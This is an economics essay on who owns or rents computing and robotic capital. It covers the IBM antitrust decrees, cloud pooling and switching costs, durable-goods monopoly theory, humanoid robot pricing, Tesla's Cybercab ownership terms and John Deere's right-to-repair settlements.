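A similar decree, which a court imposed on the United Shoe Machinery Corporation in 1953, seems to have done more to spread ownership in shoemaking. The government modelled much of the IBM decree on it. Over the next ten years, shoe factories bought about 53,000 machines that United Shoe had leased out. These may have been a better buy than used computers, which soon went out of date. United Shoe's share of sales and lease revenue fell from about 85% to 62% over the same period, but its average lease price rose. Crandall and Elzinga think the company kept prices high to let competitors in and so avoid a harsher penalty.

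The IBM decree also made the company license its patents to competitors. Better evidence on this kind of remedy comes from a separate 1956 decree, which made the telephone company Bell license its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* finds that the Bell decree increased other firms' innovation, but only outside telecommunications, the industry that Bell dominated.

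### Computers cheap enough to own

Wu's *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* reports that IBM's cheapest computers cost more than $100,000 in the 1960s, so few people could have bought one regardless of the law. The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip, removed this obstacle. Intel began selling one in 1971, and by the end of the decade Apple, Commodore and others had shown they could make a computer for less than $2,000.

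IBM entered the personal computer market in 1981 with the IBM PC. Its team wanted to finish within a year, so it bought most of the parts from other companies, including a processor from Intel and an operating system (the basic software that runs a computer) from Microsoft. Microsoft could sell the same system to anyone else. The only proprietary part was a small built-in program that started the machine and connected its parts to the software. Once competitors wrote their own versions of that program, they could build computers that ran the same software as IBM's, and buyers could choose between them on price.

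Wu gives antitrust law some of the credit. The government sued IBM again in 1969 and didn't drop the case until 1982. Just before the suit, IBM's chief executive tried to prevent it by offering software separately from hardware, which gave independent software firms room to grow. The chief executive's autobiography supports this account.

The evidence that antitrust shaped the PC is weaker. Wu accepts that IBM's team bought parts from other companies mainly to save time, but argues that haste doesn't explain why IBM let Microsoft sell to IBM's rivals. Fear of another antitrust case might explain it. Crandall and Elzinga think smaller computers were already eroding IBM's power without help from the courts. The microprocessor is probably the main reason people could afford computers, and the antitrust case may be one reason so many companies could make them.

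Competition and better chips kept prices falling. The Associated Press (2001) reported that the average personal computer cost $1,450 in 1997 and about $950 in 2001. The table shows how ownership spread, using census figures from *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger, 2001).

| Year | American households with a computer |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% |
| 1989 | 15.0% |
| 1993 | 22.8% |
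| 1997 | 36.6% |
| 2000 | 51.0% |

Tractors took roughly 25 years to make the same gain among American farms. Richer families bought computers first. In 2000, nearly nine in ten families with incomes of $75,000 or more had one, compared with nearly three in ten with incomes below $25,000. By 2015, 79% of all households had a computer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*. A different census survey found 89% in 2016, but it counted smartphones as computers.

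The spread of home computers gave people a useful tool but didn't give many of them an income from capital. In 1984, 59% of adults who used a computer at home said they were learning how to use it, and other common uses included word processing and video games. Some people ran businesses from home, but most families didn't buy a computer to earn a living.

Businesses bought computers too. The cost of a mainframe that could carry out a million instructions per second fell from $1.3 million in 1972 to less than $50,000 in 1996, and smaller machines improved even faster. Many companies could then afford their own servers, which store shared data and run programs for other machines.

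### Why companies went back to renting

Companies rented time on shared computers long before the cloud. History of Computer Communications describes how service bureaus processed other firms' data for a fee in the 1950s and 1960s, and how time-sharing later let customers use a distant computer directly. Federal agencies also used one another's computers, which by the government's own count let them avoid spending $250.8 million between 1966 and 1970.

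Amazon began renting out computers over the internet in 2006, at first for 10 cents an hour. By then, internet connections were fast enough that a company could use a server hundreds of miles away almost as easily as one in its own building. That allowed one provider to pool demand from thousands of customers.

Suppose a company needs 100 servers in an average hour, and its needs vary with a standard deviation of 30. If it wants enough servers for nearly every hour of the year, it might own 190, which is three standard deviations above the average. In an average hour, almost half of them would be idle. When a provider serves many such companies, and their busy hours are unrelated, one company's peak tends to coincide with another's quiet spell. With n customers, the provider needs:

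Servers per customer = 100 + (3 × 30)/√n

With 100 customers, a cloud provider needs 109 servers for each of them instead of 190. With 10,000 customers, it needs about 101. The saving shrinks if customers are busy at the same time, as online shops are before Christmas, so a provider benefits from having customers in different industries and time zones.

Pooling alone can't explain why the largest providers are so large, because in this example a provider with 100 customers already gets 90% of the possible saving. Bigger providers can also negotiate lower prices by buying equipment and electricity in bulk, and spread the cost of writing software and guarding against attacks over more customers.

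Customers also like paying by the hour. Suppose a server costs $3,000 a year to own, including power and upkeep, and $1 an hour to rent. A start-up that needs it for 500 hours a year pays $500 and doesn't have to raise money to buy one. Renting it day and night all year would cost $8,760, nearly three times as much as owning it. Owning is cheaper above 3,000 hours, about a third of the year, so a large company with steady needs has good reason to keep its own machines.

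### Why customers find it hard to leave

Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, estimated that Amazon received 29% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Competition among the three could still keep prices down if customers switched easily, but the providers' technology and contracts can make switching expensive.

A hypothetical online retailer pays its cloud provider $1 million a year and has built its ordering system around the provider's own database service, which no other cloud offers in the same form. A competitor offers to do the same work for 10% less. To switch, the retailer would have to spend $400,000 rewriting its software and $45,000 moving 500 terabytes of data, because its current provider charges nine cents for each gigabyte that leaves. The retailer would save $100,000 a year, so it would need about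 four and a half years to recover the cost of switching.

A committed-spend discount can make leaving even harder. If the retailer got a lower price by promising to spend $1 million a year for three years, and it leaves after the first year, it still owes $2 million. The discount benefits a customer that plans to stay, but a competitor must offer enough to cover the unpaid commitment as well as the cost of moving.

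Owning the hardware doesn't prevent this kind of lock-in. By 1996, IBM's customers could buy their mainframes, but only IBM supplied the operating systems. It usually leased the operating systems and could change the monthly fee at short notice. IBM estimated that programmers had written more than a trillion lines of specialised code for its main line of mainframes. Customers who left IBM would have had to rewrite or abandon much of their code.

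### What regulators have done about switching

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished an inquiry into cloud services in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of what British customers spent on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It concluded that data-transfer fees and technical differences between clouds discouraged switching, and objected to Microsoft charging more for some of its software when customers ran it on a competitor's cloud. It did not find that discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending harmed competition. The inquiry recommended that the authority consider using its newer powers over large digital companies against Amazon and Microsoft.

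The 1956 decree had dealt with a conflict of interest like Microsoft's. IBM ran a service bureau and also supplied machines to competing bureaus, so the decree made IBM move its bureau into a separate company and supply it on the same terms as the others.

The switching rules in the European Union's Data Act, which have applied since September 2025, are meant to make leaving a cloud provider cheaper and easier. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice, and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge a departing customer no more than its own costs for the switch, and from that date it may charge nothing for it. Providers of basic infrastructure must also help customers get comparable results on their new cloud.

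Providers cut some of their charges before the law required it. In 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped data-transfer fees for customers leaving their clouds entirely. In September 2025, Google also offered free transfers to customers in the EU and Britain who use several clouds at once. It is too early to tell whether the Act will lead many more customers to switch, since its full ban on switching charges has yet to take effect.

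With free data transfer, the retailer in the example would recover the cost of moving in four years instead of four and a half. The gain is small because nearly all of that cost is for rewriting software. The Data Act requires some services to use open interfaces, which may reduce the rewriting cost over time, but it doesn't ban penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

### Owning the device but not the data centre

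Households kept their computers when companies moved to the cloud, and more people than ever own one, if phones count. But a phone relies on servers in a data centre to stream a film or search the web, and AI has added to the work that data centres do. Computer ownership can therefore spread while the most productive computers belong to fewer owners.

Personal computers spread because they became cheap. They have become far cheaper since companies began moving to the cloud, but low prices didn't stop businesses from going back to renting once fast networks made pooling computers practical.

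Unlike the 1956 decree, which gave IBM's customers the right to buy the machines they used, the Data Act gives cloud customers no such right. Most of them would gain little from it, because a retailer that bought its servers, for example, would lose the benefit of pooling and still need a licence for the provider's software. Households can own part of the data centres by buying shares in Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but the richest tenth of Americans own most household-owned shares.

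## Whether robots will be sold or rented

Robots are more expensive to share than servers because they have to travel between customers. Whether households and small firms buy their own will depend on how many hours of work they have for a robot and whether makers want to sell.

### When owning is cheaper

Like a server, a robot is worth owning only if its owner uses it enough. Owning is cheaper than renting when:

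Hours of use per year > yearly cost of holding the robot / (hourly rent − hourly running cost)

Suppose a $20,000 robot loses a third of its value in a year, the buyer pays 7% interest, and upkeep costs $1,000. Owning it costs about $9,100 a year before running costs. If renting a similar robot costs $5 an hour and running one's own costs $0.50, the owner saves $4.50 for each hour of use. Owning is cheaper if the robot is used more than about 2,000 hours a year, or five and a half hours a day. The table changes one assumption at a time.

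| Assumption | Yearly holding cost | Break-even hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $9,100 | 2,000 |
| Robot costs $10,000 | $5,000 | 1,100 |
| Robot loses 15% of its value a year | $5,400 | 1,200 |
| Robot loses half its value a year | $12,400 | 2,800 |
| Rent is $3 an hour | $9,100 | 3,600 |

Very cheap robots are worth owning even if they do little. On the same assumptions, a $300 robot vacuum costs about $120 a year to own. If a rental firm charged $15 per delivery, a household that cleaned more than eight times a year would save money by buying.

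The hourly rent depends on how busy the rental company keeps its robots. If a $20,000 robot does 4,000 hours of paid work a year, the company needs $2.77 an hour to cover the cost of owning and running it. A rent of $5 leaves $2.23 for transport, bookings, damage and profit. Autonomy could reduce these extra costs, because a robot that can travel to the next job by itself needs no driver and can accept bookings at any hour. If paid work rose to 6,000 hours a year and the extra costs fell to $1 an hour, competition could push the rent down to about $3.

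Autonomy also gives owners more hours of use. A bakery could have its robot knead dough all night and clean by day, using it 16 hours a day, or about 5,800 hours a year. At that level of use, the bakery should buy even if the rent is only $3 an hour. A family with three hours of chores a day needs only about 1,100 hours a year and should rent even at $5. Ownership therefore suits businesses that run around the clock. Buying could also make sense for a family that hires out its robot when it has no chores, if the maker allows that.

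### Why a monopolist would rather lease

A maker without competitors has its own reason to avoid selling, which Ronald Coase explained in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972). The seller of a long-lasting product would like to charge eager customers a high price and then cut it to reach everyone else, but customers who expect the cut will wait. Coase argued that if the product lasts forever and the seller can change the price quickly, the price drops almost at once to what it would be under competition.

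Jeremy Bulow worked out a two-period version in *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982). In a simplified example, a maker's robots last two years and cost nothing to build, and there is no interest. The maker can rent out q robots in one town for a year at $10,000 − $100q each.

If the maker leases, it does best by leasing 50 robots at $5,000 each per year, which brings in $500,000 over the two years. If it sells, it will be tempted to sell more robots to the remaining customers in the second year. It then does best by selling 40 robots at $9,000 in the first year and 30 more at $3,000 in the second, for a total of $450,000. The fortieth buyer pays $9,000 because the robot provides $6,000 of use in the first year and is worth $3,000 after that.

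The maker could earn the full $500,000 from sales if customers trusted it to stop at 50 robots. Leasing removes the need for that trust, because the maker bears the loss if it lets robots become too common. Customers do better when the maker sells, and the town then has 70 robots in the second year instead of 50. In principle, then, a rule that makes a monopolist sell, like the one in IBM's 1956 decree, can spread both use and ownership.

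Buyers have good reason to worry about later price cuts. *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the Dutch leasing firm MisterGreen bought more than 4,000 Teslas, believing they would keep their value and eventually earn fares by driving themselves. Tesla then cut its new-car prices for two years, used Teslas lost value about three times as fast as other used cars, and MisterGreen went bankrupt. This is the kind of loss that buyers in Coase's theory of monopoly try to avoid, though the case doesn't confirm the theory because Tesla had plenty of competitors.

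### What else affects the maker's choice

Competition removes most of Coase's reason for leasing, since no single maker can keep robots scarce when others are selling them. Very fast obsolescence removes it too, because selling a robot that will be worthless after a year is the same as leasing it for a year.

Customers are keener to rent, however, when a robot may soon become obsolete. A hotel may hesitate to buy a delivery robot that a better model could replace within two years. China Economic Net's *Renting robots, by the month* (2026) describes Autobot Rentals, a Norwegian company that buys service robots from Chinese makers and rents them to hotels. The company also maps the building, connects the robot to the lifts and handles repairs. Its founder, Mark McGauley, calls renting "a certain stage of commercialization", which suggests that some customers may buy once robots are easier to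 run.

Renting can also give a maker better training data. Futuring Robot, a Shanghai company, rents a household robot for 3,000 yuan ($446) a month. Its co-founder Louis Shen told China Economic Net that some cheap household rentals exist mainly to collect data from real homes. The company limits each customer to a month, whereas an ordinary leasing company would prefer one who stayed for years. Each robot therefore passes through many homes and encounters different furniture, children and pets.

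Liability could push a maker toward either selling or renting. A maker that keeps ownership of its robots can inspect them and withdraw a faulty one, but as the owner it may have to pay when one hurts somebody. Selling may shift some of that liability to the buyer. Tesla requires people who buy its Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, to arrange their own insurance, although Tesla's software does all the driving. In *Tesla's Cybercab*, Muller (2026) found it unclear which insurers would cover such a car or how Tesla and the owner would divide the blame for a crash.

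A maker that leases out its robots has to finance them. Renting out 100,000 machines that cost $15,000 each to build ties up $1.5 billion, while selling them brings in cash at once. A maker short of money can instead sell to rental companies, as IBM did, and users still rent the robots.

### Robots for the home

Companies that sell directly to households often let them buy or rent a robot. The Norwegian-American company 1X offers its humanoid NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month, according to Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026). The first NEOs were due in American homes at the end of 2026. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) gives similar terms for Isaac 1, a simpler robot that sorts laundry, makes beds and tidies rooms. The cheapest humanoids come from China, where Unitree sells them in shopping centres. The table adds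 shop prices from the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报's *“从每天一万三，降到每天三千九！”人形机器人行业迎来商业化大考* (2026) and other prices from *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news.

| Robot | Price to buy | Price per month | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | $20,000 | $499 | First US homes due at the end of 2026 |
| Weave Isaac 1 | $7,999 | $449 | Preorders opened in July 2026 |
| Tuesday Labs Voxel | $20,000 (projected) | None given | 2028 or later |
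| Unitree R1 | From 39,999 yuan (about $5,900) | None given | In Chinese shops |
| Unitree G1 | From 85,000 yuan (about $12,600) | None given | In Chinese shops |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | None given | Listed for sale |

Subscription payments for 1X's NEO add up to its purchase price after 40 months, and those for Weave's Isaac 1 after 18. If the subscriptions cover upkeep, and interest and upkeep cost the same as in the first example, buying a NEO is cheaper than renting one only if it loses less than about 18% of its value a year. Buying an Isaac 1 is cheaper if it loses less than about 48% in the first year. A first-generation humanoid could easily lose more than 18% a year, so 1X's prices favour renting. Weave's prices favour buying, at least for a household that expects to keep using the robot.

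NEO isn't yet fully autonomous capital. Mielnik reports that human operators will at first control it remotely for some tasks, so customers will be paying for labour as well as a machine. Orders are weak evidence of demand, because a customer can reserve a NEO or a Voxel for $200. Voxel also still needs a major hardware redesign, according to *Media Monitor*.

### Who buys humanoids now

Makers are shipping far more humanoids than a year ago. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than 19,000 of them in China, according to 中国证券报. IDC puts the growth at 432%, while Koetsier reported 272% for the same months, so the firms that track shipments must be counting differently. Unitree had built about 18,000 humanoids by August. Agibot, a competitor, delivered its 20,000th robot in September, though that total includes other types of robot.

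These figures don't separate households from firms, but many of the known buyers are businesses. Agibot's 20,000th robot went to Chimelong, a Chinese theme-park operator, which uses more than 300 Agibot robots in one park to guide visitors, serve in shops and perform. Tesla has begun building production versions of Optimus. It intends to supply businesses first, and probably to lease the robots instead of selling them.

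Small rental firms are another important group of buyers. *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026) describes Ai Lin, a Hangzhou livestreamer who paid $30,000 for a humanoid and rents it out for 3,000 yuan ($443) a day to draw crowds at exhibitions and help with marriage proposals. At that rate, Ai would recover the purchase price after 68 days of rentals, before other costs. Ai thinks few people buy humanoids because the robots can't yet operate on their own and are "basically oversized toys".

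So many people have bought robots to rent out that rents have fallen sharply. On Qingtian Zu, a large rental platform that Agibot helped to found, the starting price of a robot for a company's annual party fell from 13,300 yuan a day in December 2025 to 3,899 in October 2026. Unitree's G1 cost 6,000–8,000 yuan a day with staff in late 2025 and about 3,000 a year later. Wang Haobo, who runs a robot entertainment business, told 中国证券报 that small firms with idle robots were renting them out cheaply. Ownership has spread in this market, and competition among owners has quickly reduced what each robot earns.

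The number of owners is harder to establish. 每日商报's *人形机器人日租从万元跌到千元 机器人租赁走向“量增价跌”* (2026) cites a business database that listed 153,000 robot-rental firms in China in April 2026. That is several times the number of humanoids Unitree and Agibot had together built, so most of those firms must rent out other kinds of robot or have none.

China's rental boom is weak evidence of whether people will rent robots for everyday work. A company that wants a dancing robot at its annual party needs it for one evening, so it would rent even if robots were cheap. Qingtian Zu says entertainment now makes up only about 27% of its orders, marketing 25% and light industry 10%. But one Hangzhou rental dealer told 每日商报 that customers still mostly ask whether a robot can dance, pose for photographs and interact with guests.

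Futuring Robot rents robots to households by the month. Each robot costs more than 20,000 yuan to build, which the rent covers in about seven months if the robot is always booked. In August 2026, bookings ran into December. So some families will pay for a robot by the month, but we can't tell whether they would rather own one, because the company wants its robots to keep moving between homes.

Chinese government policy also favours renting. In June 2026, China's industry ministry and the regulator of its state-owned firms encouraged leasing and pay-per-use, to spare customers the upfront cost of humanoids. A development zone in Beijing pays 10% of the rental cost of qualifying projects, up to 3 million yuan a year for each firm. Unlike the New Deal's farm loans, these subsidies help firms use machines that somebody else owns.

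### Company fleets of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide better evidence than humanoids because people already pay to ride in them every day. The largest American service, Waymo, belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet and carries passengers in its own fleet. According to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), it had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. It would fund the expansion partly with $5 billion that it had just borrowed, far more than an individual with one taxi could borrow.

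Even a car with no driver to pay costs money to move between customers. Waymo completed about 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from state data that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The cars drove more than eight miles for each ride, while the average passenger travelled 4.25 miles.

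Hubbard thinks Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or sent empty ones to prepare for service in new areas, so the share of empty driving could fall again. Robotaxis can't avoid some empty driving, though, and a private car that parks where its owner gets out mostly does. Private owners would lose this advantage only if there were so many passengers that a robotaxi's next one was always nearby.

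Other companies are also planning fleets. The ride-hailing firm Bolt has chosen Nvidia's software to drive at least 25,000 Lucid cars in Europe, according to *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026). Lucid would be selling these cars to a firm rather than to individuals. Toyota will start testing a ride-hailing fleet with Waymo's technology in Japan in 2027 (Toyota, 2026). The two companies say only that they will "continue to explore" self-driving technology for cars that people own.

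### Private cars that were meant to earn fares

Elon Musk, by contrast, said in 2019 that Tesla owners would be able to add their cars to a company taxi network and make as much as $30,000 a year in gross profit from each. Some paid up to $15,000 for Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. By September 2026, none could run their car as a robotaxi, Lambert writes.

Tesla has been running its own taxis instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla said its Robotaxi service was operating in seven metropolitan areas, but the service is much smaller than Waymo's. It had only 34 cars in Houston in October, according to *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still has a safety driver.

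In September, Tesla began asking businesses if they wanted to buy fleets of Cybercabs, run them on its network and split the revenue. Dow (2026) notes in *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales* that private owners were still excluded. Tesla now aims to include them in the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that their cars would join a fleet managed by Tesla and drive unsupervised only in zones it has approved. Tesla has not yet said how much owners would earn or who would insure the cars, according to Mehrotra (2026) in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*.

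Lambert argues that if Cybercab fleets were profitable, Tesla would keep the cars for itself. That would be right if Tesla could raise money as cheaply as its customers and look after cars in every city as well as a local firm. Otherwise, it might sell profitable cars to expand faster, much as hotel chains franchise profitable hotels. Tesla would also take part of the fares, so it could profit from cars that buyers had paid for, while the buyers carried the risk of the cars losing value. That risk can be large enough to bankrupt a buyer, as it did MisterGreen.

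In November 2026, Tesla offered to sell the Cybercab to selected customers for $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month, which covers the self-driving software, routine maintenance and roadside help. In October, Tesla was still putting every Cybercab it built into its own fleet, and it planned to deliver a small number to customers by the end of the year, according to Potter in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*.

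If a Cybercab loses a fifth of its value in a year, interest is 7% and insurance costs $1,500, owning one costs about $13,200 a year, including the subscription but not electricity. If electricity costs five cents a mile and robotaxi fares are $1.50 a mile, owning is cheaper for someone who travels more than 9,100 miles a year. At a fare of $1 a mile, the break-even distance rises to 13,900 miles.

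An owner who could earn $6,000 a year by letting the car carry passengers would break even at 5,000 miles. But the purchase agreement forbids owners to earn money from ride-hailing or deliveries without Tesla's permission. They generally can't lend the car unless they ride along, and they need Tesla's permission to sell it. Muller reports that an unauthorised sale carries a penalty of at least $50,000, more than the price of the car, and that Tesla can disable the car remotely. Of the rights on Honoré's list, the buyer gets the right to use the car, while Tesla largely controls the rights to take income from it and to sell it.

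Other makers may offer better terms. Tensor has designed a self-driving car for private owners instead of taxi fleets and promised the first deliveries in 2026 (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня*). The owner can drive the car or summon it. If several companies sold such cars, Tesla would find it harder to keep its restrictions.

Until then, the limits on resale could also make a Cybercab harder to buy on credit. A lender that needs Tesla's permission to resell a repossessed car may charge more for the loan or refuse to lend.

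## What a buyer controls when the maker keeps the software

A farmer who had paid for a Farmall tractor in 1925 could repair, alter or sell it without asking its maker, International Harvester. The buyer of a Cybercab has far less freedom, because the car moves only when Tesla's software drives it. If the owner cancels the $299 monthly subscription, or Tesla suspends the account, the car can't go on public roads, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026). Owners of other Teslas can still drive by hand if they stop paying for self-driving.

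A general-purpose robot can do nothing useful without software, so it is more like the Cybercab than the Farmall. Whoever controls the software has much of the residual control over the robot, even if someone else holds the title.

### How makers keep control after a sale

A software licence can limit what a buyer may resell. Under OhmniLabs' *Terms of Sale* for its robots, the words "purchase" and "sell" mean "license" wherever they refer to software. American copyright law lets the owner of a copy of a program resell it. In 2010, in a case about a man who had tried to sell used copies of the design program AutoCAD on eBay, a federal appeals court ruled that a customer who had only licensed a copy did not have that right. The owner of an old robot might likewise be able to sell the body but not the program that runs it.

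Makers can control repairs by pairing electronic parts with machines. Each part has an identity number, and the machine won't work with a new part until a technician registers its number using the maker's diagnostic software. A mechanic without that software can't complete the repair, even after fitting the right part correctly.

Updates let a maker change a machine after selling it. Neato Robotics' *End-User License Agreement* for its robot vacuums requires owners to accept automatic updates or not use the software. An update can add a skill or fix a fault, but it can also remove a feature or block another company's parts. A maker can also use the connection that delivers updates to shut a machine down, as Tesla can with a Cybercab.

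Some machines also need the maker's servers. Embodied, a Californian company, sold Moxie, a $799 robot companion for children that relied on remote servers to hold a conversation. When a funding round fell through in December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing and that the robots would soon stop working. Families who had paid in full could not keep the service running themselves.

A maker can also control what an owner earns if it runs the network where the machine finds paid work. Tesla bans unauthorised paid work with a Cybercab, both on its own Robotaxi network and on other companies' platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026). If Tesla eventually allows paid work only on its own network, owners can't threaten to take their cars to Uber, so Tesla can keep more of each fare.

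### Tesla's driving software

Until February 2026, Americans could buy Tesla's Full Self-Driving software for $8,000 or rent it for $99 a month, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026). Tesla then offered it only by subscription in the United States. In China, Tesla still charged a one-time price of 64,000 yuan (about $9,400) in early December, but 人间百味集 (2026) reported rumours that subscriptions would soon replace it there too, in *特斯拉FSD6.4万买断或取消，美国月租99美元*.

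The old American price would pay for 81 months of subscription, or almost seven years. Drivers who sell the car sooner pay less by subscribing, and they can stop if the software disappoints them. Those who keep the car longer pay more and have no protection if the price rises. Musk gave no reason for the change, but Bloomberg notes that his pay depends partly on Tesla reaching 10 million active subscriptions. Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* reports that it had 1.74 million in October 2026. Three-quarters of Tesla's third-quarter deliveries in North America came with the software, up from 55% in the second quarter.

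Many customers are willing to rent software for a car they own. But they can cancel and still have a working car, which limits what Tesla can charge them. Cybercab owners don't have that option, and Tesla can raise their fee with only 30 days' notice.

An owner who travels 600 miles a month would pay $900 to make the same trips by robotaxi at $1.50 a mile. On the assumptions used earlier, electricity and insurance for a Cybercab cost about $155 a month. The owner has already paid for the car, so keeping the subscription is cheaper than taking robotaxis at any fee below $745 a month, about two and a half times the present $299. Raising the fee that far would scare off new customers, and Musk has called $299 too high and suggested about $115. Still, the owner has to rely on Tesla's restraint, or its fear of losing sales, to keep the fee down.

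Tesla also decides where the car can go. Potter reports in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that the company's Robotaxi service covers parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida, and that Tesla can change the boundaries. An owner who moved to Chicago couldn't use the car there and couldn't sell it without Tesla's consent.

### What John Deere's customers could not repair

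The longest fight over software in a purchased machine is about tractors. Deere & Company, which makes John Deere farm machinery, also makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on it. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, Deere supplied the full version only to its authorised dealers.

Farmers and independent mechanics had to call a dealer for many repairs because they lacked the dealers' tools for clearing electronic fault codes, pairing new parts, and restarting a machine after an emissions system problem had shut it down. Dealers also had troubleshooting guides that farmers could not search. A farmer who knew what was wrong with a combine harvester might still have to wait for a dealer while the crop stood in the field.

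U.S. PIRG, a consumer group that campaigns for repair rights, estimated in 2023 that such restrictions on farm equipment cost American farmers $4.2 billion a year. About $3 billion of that came from lost working time, and the rest was the extra cost of dealer repairs. The group extrapolated from a small survey of farmers, so its estimate is rough.

In 2022, 18 lawsuits against Deere became a single case in a federal court in Illinois, according to AgNavigator's *John Deere to pay $99m in right-to-repair settlement, amid ongoing FTC litigation* (2026). The FTC brought its own suit in January 2025, and five states took part, alleging that Deere had illegally monopolised repairs by withholding its tools. Deere called the suit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repair services because it did not directly provide them (Raza, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own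 equipment*, 2026). But Deere's dealers use its parts when they do repairs, so the company can profit from work it doesn't do itself.

### The Deere settlements

In April 2026, Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle the farmers' case, with no finding of wrongdoing. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* puts the amount left after legal fees at about $79 million for more than 200,000 farmers, or about $395 each. Willie Cade, who campaigns for farmers' repair rights, calculated that this was less than a typical 500-acre farm pays for one dealer visit. The deal would also stop the farmers it covers from suing Deere over repairs again. Wilson Farms, one of the plaintiffs, filed a 53-page objection.

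Deere's settlement with the FTC, announced on July 8, gives farmers no money but much better access to repair tools. For ten years, Deere must offer them and independent mechanics tools equivalent to those its dealers have. Both settlements require "fair and reasonable" terms, but 404 Media reports that the FTC's version bases prices on what dealers pay. Deere's dealers may not retaliate against customers who do their own repairs, and farmers can still sue the company.

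The agreement also covers future tools once more than half of Deere's American dealers have them. If Deere gave a new tool to only 45% of those dealers, it could withhold the tool from farmers, but most of the dealers would also go without it.

The FTC settlement becomes binding only when a judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July. *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reports that some people who welcomed the terms have questioned why the government did not go to trial. A verdict against Deere would have been a warning to makers of other machines, including robots. The settlement applies only to Deere and leaves open whether withholding repair software is illegal.

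### One household robot's terms

1X's humanoid robot NEO shows how these kinds of control could combine in a home. The table draws on the company's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), its launch announcement and eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*.

| Means of control | What applies to NEO |
|---|---|
| Software licence | Terms of Sale, which 1X presents at the time of purchase |
| Repairs | 1X's own service team offers maintenance in the home |
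| Subscription | Optional, with a six-month minimum; the customer then renews or returns the robot |
| Remote updates | 1X promises new abilities with every update |
| Link to the maker | Staff may see some camera and sensor data, and can help with tasks NEO can't do alone |
| Earning money | Domestic use only, and no resale |

The resale ban in the pre-order terms applies to people who buy NEO as well as to those who subscribe. Read literally, the terms forbid a family that pays $20,000 for the robot to hire it out to a neighbour or sell it when a better model appears. The company may mainly want to stop people from buying early robots to resell at a profit, and the Terms of Sale could be less restrictive. Customers can read the Terms of Sale before they commit, because 1X refunds the deposit to anyone who cancels within 14 days of being invited to order.

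The remote link may matter more to owners than the licence does. OODA Loop notes that 1X has not specified which tasks NEO will do by itself at launch. A buyer who doesn't want 1X's staff to see into the house might have to give up some of the chores that justified the price.

### Why makers want to keep control

A robot strong enough to lift an adult out of bed can also injure one. If the owner installs untested software, the maker can't predict how the robot will move, but may still be sued after an accident. A software flaw could also let a stranger watch through a robot's cameras or move its arms, and the maker can fix every robot overnight only if it doesn't have to wait for each owner to agree.

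Some machines also need help from the maker's staff. Tesla employees currently move stuck Cybercabs remotely because the software that would let owners do it isn't finished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

A maker is paid once for each robot it sells but has to pay for support every year. Suppose it has sold 100,000 robots and spends $20 million a year on updates, security and servers, which is $200 per robot, or about $17 a month. If it charges no fee, it has to fund support for old robots from sales of new ones, and may have to abandon the old ones if sales fall. A modest subscription could therefore protect buyers from what happened to Moxie's owners.

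These reasons justify some kinds of control better than others. Safety is a good reason for compulsory updates, and running costs are a good reason for a fee. Neither explains why a Cybercab's owner can't use it to carry paying passengers when Tesla uses identical cars as taxis. In a 2021 report to Congress, the FTC found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' reasons for restricting repairs. But the report focused on products such as phones and cars, and a badly repaired humanoid could do more harm than a badly repaired phone.

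### What the law can give back

Repair laws let owners choose who fixes a machine, which should reduce repair prices and waiting times. Colorado passed one for farm equipment in 2023. Oregon's 2024 law stops makers of many consumer electronics from using parts pairing to block independent repairs, but it exempts farm machinery. A law like Oregon's might cover a humanoid in a family's home but probably wouldn't cover the same robot in a bakery.

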